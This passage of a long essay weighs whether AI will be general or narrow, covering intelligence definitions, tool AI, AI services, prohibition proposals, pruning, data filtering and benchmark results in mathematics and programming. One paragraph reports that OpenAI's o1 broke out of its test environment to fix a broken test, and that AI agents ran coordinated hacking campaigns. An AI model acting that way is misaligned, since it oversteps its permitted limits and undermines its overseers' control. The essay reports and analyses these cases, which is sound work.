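Goldfeder and colleagues take this to mean that no general-purpose method can work best on every problem, so a definition of intelligence that covers anything computable is not feasible. The first claim is correct, but a system can be very useful across thousands of tasks without being the best possible system for any of them. The theorem also applies to specialised systems such as chess engines and protein models, which do no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. They succeed because their inductive biases suit their own problems, and the theorem does not determine how many real problems a single bias could suit.

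### Real problems have structure in common

The number of problems one bias can suit depends on what the world is like. Goldblum and colleagues analyse this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the string produces it is at most 2^−19, or about one in 500,000.

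The theorem gives equal weight to every dataset, and nearly all possible datasets look like coin tosses, unlike real data. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of figures on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to predict the answers and could compress them, although the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 also strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random weights had the same bias.

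This is good evidence that one learner can suit very different kinds of data. The evidence probably makes the world look somewhat more orderly than it is, because researchers tend to collect and share datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. A preference for simplicity also doesn't make a system good at every simple problem straight away. But the result fits the trend in machine learning, where designs built for a single field, such as hand-made image features, have largely given way to one kind of network that handles text, images and sound.

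Ebtekar and colleagues point out a gap in this reply, which is that the past success of simple explanations doesn't logically guarantee that they will work on the next problem. If each whole problem counts as a single example, the theorem applies again at this higher level, and past problems give no information about future ones. The same is true of evolution. A population of creatures that began with every possible rule in equal numbers would do no better than chance on a new test, however many earlier tests had killed off the failures.

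Their solution is an ideal learner that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, where a program may draw on any information the learner already has. They prove that, up to a fixed constant,

loss of the ideal learner − loss of a specialist ≤ information the specialist has and the ideal learner lacks

"Loss" here is a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens, and "information" means information about the data being predicted. A specialist can therefore beat the ideal general learner by a wide margin only if the specialist's designers knew something that the general learner had no access to. If both can learn from the same chemistry books, specialising in chemistry brings no lasting advantage in prediction.

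No computer can run this learner, because it would need unlimited time and memory, so the proof doesn't show that any existing model will match specialists. It does show that any advantage specialists have must come from knowing more or from limits on computing power. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour them over a general learner with the same information.

### The case from finite resources

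Goldfeder and colleagues' best argument is about limited resources. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each task shrinks towards zero. They see the same pressure in nature, where an animal adapted to many habitats is seldom ideally suited to any of them, and in markets, where customers abandon products that do an important job badly. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures. LeCun says much the same about proteins in a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, though he also mentions hopes for more generic scientific models.

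The argument is weaker if tasks have groundwork in common. Suppose that learning to read, reason and follow instructions costs g units of computing, and each of N professions then costs another c. The totals are

N separate specialists: N(g + c)

one generalist: g + Nc

With g = 90, c = 10 and N = 10, the specialists cost 1,000 units and the generalist 190. If g were zero, the totals would be equal. But a developer who cared about only one profession could spend all 190 units on it, leaving 100 after g for professional training instead of 10. So even when the professions have a lot in common, a specialist can be better at its own job for the same money, though a generalist covers many jobs far more cheaply. The calculation also leaves out negative transfer, where learning one task harms performance on another.

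Goldfeder and colleagues also count specialisation inside a model as support for their view. Some large models send each query to only a few of their internal parts, and the paper presents this as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work. This may describe the engineering fairly, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If a model that predicts how proteins fold and plans household chores counts as a group of specialists whenever it has internal divisions, no success by a general-purpose model could count against the view. A customer who buys one system for a hundred jobs will probably not care how it divides the work internally.

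They also say they accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model, but they think such a model will still benefit from specialising in proteins.

### Two formal definitions of intelligence

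Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to put all intelligence on a single scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

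π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

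The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that would predict 10.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this scale because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all the others, including trivially simple ones. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. Legg and Hutter add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. This comparison shows that people are much more flexible than a machine that beats them at chess, although LeCun uses the game to show how limited people are.

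Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But an agent can score highly without being strong in all of them. The definition weights environments unequally, so the no-free-lunch average does not apply and some agents score higher than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also describe the definition as one of ability rather than learning. But the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it must learn how that environment works to earn much reward.

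A more serious problem is that no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

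In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from earlier ones. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough data. By this standard, a chess program that needed millions of practice games to play very well may be less intelligent than a child who plays a decent game after a weekend.

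*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns this into a test by counting how many actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people who are also seeing it for the first time. An AI beats the benchmark when it is at least as efficient as people on average across a hidden set of games. Counting actions puts people and machines on the same scale, but it ignores the computation behind each action. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a test may measure skill at one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

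### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks the definition covers: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they find a fault in every rival definition.

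| Definition | Do or learn? | Range of tasks | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | Cognitive abilities of an educated adult | Not consistent, because people are not general |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable human work | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |
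| Chollet | Learn | Human-like tasks | Not consistent, because he admits human generality is limited |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learn | Anything people can do, plus other useful tasks | None |

Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They consider it closest to Chollet's definition, but they don't want to call it general or use human performance as the benchmark.

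Speed of learning is a sensible measure, and it highlights a real weakness of existing systems. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, co-lead of Google's Gemini programme, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still cannot learn from experience. Even so, SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. Someone still has to choose the tasks, the standard a system must reach and the unit for measuring its speed, which could be hours, examples or computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not specify what makes a task useful, so the limit on which tasks count is as vague as "economically valuable work".

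Much of the dispute is also about words. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at any human task would be general in the ordinary sense, and it would come close to what most writers call superintelligence. Because AI research is one of those tasks, a strategist who worries about automated research would have the same reason to worry about SAI, so adopting the new name would not end the race. The remaining factual disagreement is over whether the fastest learner will be one broad model or a collection of different systems.

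The paper favours a collection. Its authors recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, and "world models", which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan. They think the field has put too much effort into language models that predict one token at a time. But OpenAI's language models have since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, the test closest to SAI's measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, and that the standard software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special set-up. The test consists of puzzle games, so the scores don't show that such models learn a profession quickly, but they make it harder to argue that broad language models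 can't adapt.

### Do errors build up over long tasks?

Goldfeder and colleagues have a more specific reason for doubting language models. They write that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially" as the output gets longer. The claim comes from a 2024 lecture in which LeCun gave the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as

P = (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each token. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. On these figures, a model could almost never finish a long piece of work.

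The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish programs, because they run tests and fix what fails. If an agent caught and repaired 99% of its errors, e would fall to one in 100,000, and the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an unrepaired error would rise to about 90%.

Models in 2026 completed long tasks that would be nearly impossible under the formula at ordinary error rates. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, and beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The proof is especially relevant because one false step can invalidate it. These successes can't be used to calculate an error rate, though, because they don't show how many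 attempts failed.

OpenAI's experiment also suggests that agents fail at long tasks partly because they lose their earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the official testing software. Its score tripled when OpenAI kept its earlier reasoning available and compacted old material so that the record would still fit. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The model's weights had not changed, so much of the failure came from lost memory rather than an inevitable build-up of errors.

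LeCun's formula is more accurate when an agent can't check its work or undo its mistakes. An agent that sends payments, deletes files or gives medical advice may do lasting harm before it notices an error, and the risk grows with the length of the task.

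## The view that useful AI can be kept narrow

Some people accept that generality makes AI decisive and conclude that developers should limit that generality. They think AI can help cure diseases and write software without anyone building a system that outperforms people at everything and acts on its own. Few of them want AI to be as narrow as a chess engine. Some would restrict what a system may do without permission, some would keep certain abilities from being combined in one system, and others would ban only the most powerful systems. These proposals could all fail if unrestricted systems are more useful, or if developers don't know how to make a strong system narrow.

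### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the idea of "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was explaining why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. He complained that the institute simply assumed an advanced AI would be an agent with a goal to maximise. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

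Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by what it does after calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. A tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. The program could still be as intelligent and general as anyone liked, so Karnofsky was proposing to limit its autonomy, not its breadth.

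Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that engineers could run the self-improvement for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect more data. He proposed that the tool treat its data as fixed and tell people what else would be worth collecting. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the way to stop them was through security measures. His last reply is a fair point against the institute, but it doesn't show that tools could compete with agents.

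Language models match only part of what Karnofsky described. Developers can have an agent's scaffolding show each command to a person before running it. But Karnofsky also expected people to see the options and their scores, and a neural network doesn't normally contain such a list, so the person often has to judge a command from the model's own explanation. *Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the answer may be to put the AI itself to work on it, because the AI is the most capable resource its owner has.

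### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to replace the idea of a single superintelligent agent with a large collection of services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he called this "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 talk with the same title, he explained that "comprehensive" has the same role here as "general" has in AGI. The collection can eventually do almost anything because one of its services is developing new services.

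A hospital that wants software to schedule its operating theatres could use one AI service to interpret the request and ask questions, and others to propose designs, build and test the program, and monitor it in use. None of these services needs a goal beyond its own task, and the finished scheduler cannot redesign itself. Because services can also do AI research, Drexler thinks AI could greatly speed up its own development without a self-modifying agent.

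A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation, which a system does better if it knows some chemistry, history and psychology. But the task ends when the system returns the text, and training for both quality and efficiency discourages it from computing anything else. This is a much looser kind of narrowness than AlphaZero's, and it fits language models fairly well. Drexler restated his AI services model for them in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He doesn't claim that services are inherently safe, since criminals could use them and they could make dangerous agents easier to build.

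### Where intelligence, generality and autonomy meet

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaZero lacks generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions lacks autonomy. A system with all three properties could find a way to reach its goal that nobody had foreseen, act on it without asking, and outwit the people trying to stop it.

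Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as AI that autonomously performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building it, mainly by capping the computing power that developers use to train and run models. He would also impose the strictest legal liability on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. His version of tool AI can include general-purpose AI at an ordinary human level if people have "guaranteed control" over it.

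That condition is hard to meet because nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee for a large neural network. A cap on computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would apply even to a very large model that only predicted the weather, and it would not stop a developer from turning a smaller general model into an agent.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes AI tools but calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports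 that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates.

The statement would still allow companies to build autonomous agents, and even an AI that matched the best experts in every field without far surpassing them. If the feedback argument is right, a ban at that point may come too late. An AI that automated AI research might not count as superintelligence, yet its developer might be only months from building a system that did. An effective law would probably have to restrict some of the steps toward superintelligence. The statement doesn't specify which ones, and this probably helped it attract such a wide range of signatories.

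### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a corporate version of this view in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and described systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He thought a series of superintelligences for fields such as medicine would be easier to contain than one system for everything. In *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Axios interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to AGI.

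Suleyman's examples are broader than this description suggests. His medical example, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while he puts the best human doctors at about 20%. MAI-DxO is a narrow service, but it works by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it got its best result with OpenAI's o3. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and feel supported, which would be a very broad product. Microsoft does make some specialised models, such as the code-generation model MAI-Code-1-Flash, which appears in Gizmodo's *Microsoft is exploiting legal fears to sell its powerful new AI model*.

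In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft forbids models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations, producing violent or sexually explicit content, or trying to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet training models on these principles (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It planned to revise them after a public consultation and use them from 2027.

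A very general model could obey all of these rules, because they concern how a model behaves, not how many tasks it can do. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), the draft also predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade. Microsoft seems to have shifted its emphasis from keeping superintelligence specialised to keeping it under control.

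| Proposal | What it would allow | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | AI of any breadth that only gives answers | AI that carries out its own recommendations |
| Comprehensive AI services | Services and agents for bounded tasks, including AI research | Nothing by law, but it makes an open-ended, self-modifying agent unnecessary |
| Aguirre's limits | Narrow AI, and general AI under guaranteed control | Systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy |
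| Statement on Superintelligence | Everything short of superintelligence | Superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Humanist superintelligence | Superhuman AI under human control, preferably for specific fields | Evading oversight, and listed harmful uses |

Microsoft's rules apply to no other company. Suleyman acknowledges a "collective action problem", in which less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely than his.

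### Why agents may beat tools

The independent writer Gwern thinks this problem is built into the idea of tool AI. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason why agents will outcompete tools.

The economic reason is again that people are a bottleneck. If a person has to approve every trade, better trading software can speed up decisions only so far. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Users who come to trust a tool may also stop checking its answers, so keeping a person in charge does not guarantee safety.

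The technical reason is that acting helps a system to learn and think. Researchers who analyse a trial as the results come in can often stop it after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Similarly, an AI can learn more efficiently if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

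The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. It also covers only success at the task, and a company may reasonably prefer a slightly worse tool to an agent that occasionally deletes its customer records. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

Drexler agrees with part of this. He expects people to want AI that plans and acts, and thinks competition in markets and on battlefields can push them to hand over fast tactical decisions. He thinks they have less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. He also sees little reason to build an open-ended agent that modifies itself, since a collection of services could provide anything useful it might do. This is convincing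 for an airline that wants a better timetable, but less so for an investor who only wants more money and is willing to let an agent decide what business to start.

### What the agents of 2026 suggest

Software development offers the best test of Gwern's economic argument. As Gwern would predict, Demirer and colleagues found that developers increased their code output far more once they had added autonomous agents than with autocomplete alone, which is close to a pure tool. Human bottlenecks held back releases, and companies' strong incentive to remove them may add to the pressure for autonomy.

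The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models became very capable, and got most of their knowledge, by predicting existing text that they did not choose. The growing importance of reinforcement learning and of extra computation at the time of use fits Gwern's argument better. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning also fits, because Gwern lists the use of long-term memory among the advantages of agents.

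Drexler was largely right about how companies would organise the work. Agents mostly do jobs that people give them, and their developers train the next model separately. Google DeepMind's partly automated research also resembles what he described. But Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining focused components, whereas a few general models now translate, write code and help with research. This makes a service's limits easier to remove. With new instructions and more tools, the model behind a translation service can become an agent with a much wider remit.

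Giving an agent a narrow task does not guarantee that it will stay within narrow limits, either. Woollacott reports that Microsoft justified the urgency of its draft code by citing recent "large scale, highly coordinated, and persistent hacking campaigns" by AI agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It argues that developers can't make AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to produce more agent-like behaviour. These incidents show that developers can't rely on the task description alone to limit an agent, though they don't show how often agents exceed their limits.

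### Can a network learn a narrow skill by itself?

Even if everyone agreed to build only narrow systems, engineers would still need to know how to make good ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI* using an artificial task. A small neural network receives a string of ones and zeros and must compute whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Extra control bits indicate which positions count. In each of four simple tasks, the answer depends on 4 of 64 positions, and in the combined task it depends on all 16 positions used in the simple tasks.

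The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and combined tasks. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

Odd-or-even questions are hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, so its errors barely indicate that it is getting close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The researchers suggest that a network with broader training works out the four small answers in its first layer and combines them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which is consistent with this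 explanation.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero didn't need broad training either. In its early games it faced an opponent as weak as itself, so it probably met easy problems before hard ones. Training a system only on its own field is most promising where the field offers a similar progression. Drafting a good contract builds on broader knowledge, including ordinary language and how businesses work, and a system that has learned those is no longer very narrow.

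### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Engineers can instead train a broad model and then remove the skills they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units of calculation in a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of odd-or-even tasks and tried to keep only one. They deleted, or "pruned", the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted, then restored lost performance with further training. In many networks the two skills were entangled, so even after heavy pruning the researchers could recover some of the unwanted skill. How much they could recover varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

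They had more success when they trained the network further on the wanted skill before pruning it, while minimising

L + λ Σ ‖θ_g‖, summed over every neuron g

L is the error on the wanted skill. θ_g stands for the weights attached to neuron g, and ‖θ_g‖ is their combined size, the square root of the sum of their squares. λ sets how strongly training penalises large weights. The penalty tends to reduce all the weights of an unnecessary neuron to zero together. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

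In one test, the researchers started with a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits and tried to make a small one that recognised only the even ones. Pruning needed fewer examples than training a new network or distilling one from the original. It could also produce smaller networks that were still 97% accurate, whereas the other methods could not reliably do so with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

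Pruning was also efficient for language models. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code much better than models they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. But after enough further training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so the model does not seem to keep its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons.

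The researchers did not test whether the pruned language model had lost its other abilities, so their results support pruning as an efficient way to make a small specialist but provide little evidence that it makes a safer one. They also think the long-term prospects of narrow AI depend on what general models have learned. Engineers should in principle be able to transfer the skills they want to a smaller model if the general model contains a large collection of separate skills, but it may be hard to build an equally strong narrow system if a single unified method underlies them all.

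### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer may want to remove only a few dangerous subjects from a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data and then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models knew much less about the filtered subjects and performed about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the subjects during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This is a serious advantage for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

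Filtering works best for knowledge that appears in recognisable documents. A developer can remove papers on making a virus more dangerous, but examples of planning, persuasion and general reasoning occur in almost every kind of text, so filtering can't easily stop a model from learning those skills. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search engine could look it up, so a developer who filters the training data may also have to restrict what the agent can read.

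## Do general models overtake specialised ones?

Keeping AI narrow would mean giving up little if narrow systems did their own jobs as well as general systems do. In mathematics and contest programming, general models have already overtaken purpose-built systems, within a year or two. Medical studies have produced mixed results on which kind is better, and specialised systems still lead at predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather and playing chess.

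These comparisons are hard to interpret because people call three different things "specialised". AlphaZero and AlphaFold are networks trained from scratch on one kind of data. Fine-tuned models start out general and are then trained further for a particular use. Many commercial products are even less specialised. A company connects a language model to a library of sources and writes detailed instructions for it. A general model that beats one of these products has only beaten another language model with added sources and instructions, so the result is poor evidence of how it would compare with AlphaFold.

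### Mathematics

Google DeepMind (2024) tested two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's training method. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so a correct proof gives as clear a training reward as a win at chess. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed two to three days of computation.

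A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of its general model Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general model. The problems change each year, so the extra seven points are only a rough measure of progress. This version of Gemini was also partly specialised, because Google DeepMind had given it extra training in mathematical reasoning and some hints on Olympiad problems.

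AlphaProof still had one advantage, because Lean can check its proofs automatically. Olympiad graders had to read Gemini's proofs, which were written in ordinary language. Such reasoning is difficult to verify, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains.

In May 2026 a general model solved a famous research problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does better, with

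n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is a small number, but it doesn't shrink, so the new arrangements eventually beat the grid by a factor that grows without limit.

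OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner. It says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, equip it to search for proofs or target it at this problem. It had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They write that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex. Because the model was internal, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how general its training was.

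Broad knowledge clearly helped. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, using results well known in algebraic number theory but that nobody expected to matter for plane geometry. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, thinks people missed the construction because it required an unlikely combination. Someone had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to be worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory.

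AlphaGeometry 2 could not have found this construction, because its rules cover only school geometry. But everything the model used was mathematics, so a system trained on all of mathematics and little else might have found it too. The result is good evidence that breadth across mathematics helps, and weaker evidence that training on unrelated subjects, such as contract law, makes a model better at mathematics.

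Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, but he was relieved to learn that it contained a counterexample and not a proof of the conjecture. He suspects that a few short hints would have led an expert to it, far fewer than some celebrated human proofs would need. On this view, AI has an advantage on problems that need wide reading and a lot of patience, and may be weaker where the solution requires a major new idea. But Gowers did not expect progress to level off.

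The systems behind later proofs in 2026 were also fairly general. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, also finished *Pokémon FireRed*. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers ran a general model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the unit-distance problem without internet access, using specialised scaffolding they had designed for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The scaffolding carried partial results, objections and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds, and the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The researchers did this after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that the conjecture was false. Gowers thinks a hint to look for a counterexample would have greatly helped a human expert. It would have helped the agents too if any of it reached them.

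### Programming contests

OpenAI compared the two approaches more directly in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It built a specialised version of o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. To make this version, called o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems, and its engineers then designed a strategy for choosing which answers to submit.

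The strategy divided each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned score and the number of tests their programs failed, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the same as the median contestant. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156, so the engineers' strategy added 57 points.

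OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model. It had o3 write about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had developed a testing strategy in training, without anyone designing one for it. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs.

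OpenAI also rated its systems on simulated contests from the website CodeForces.

| System | What OpenAI added | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | (starting point) | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | Extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejection of programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | Grouping and ranking of programs | 2214 |
| o3 | More reinforcement learning, with no hand-built strategy | 2724 |

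Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and o3, the next general model, scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. The comparison was not controlled, because OpenAI used much more computing power to train o3. o3 might also have scored higher with a similar selection strategy. Still, the comparison shows that a year or so of general progress can improve results more than a lot of careful engineering for one contest.

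That engineering is still useful to people who don't have the newest model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. With this method, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest.

### Medicine

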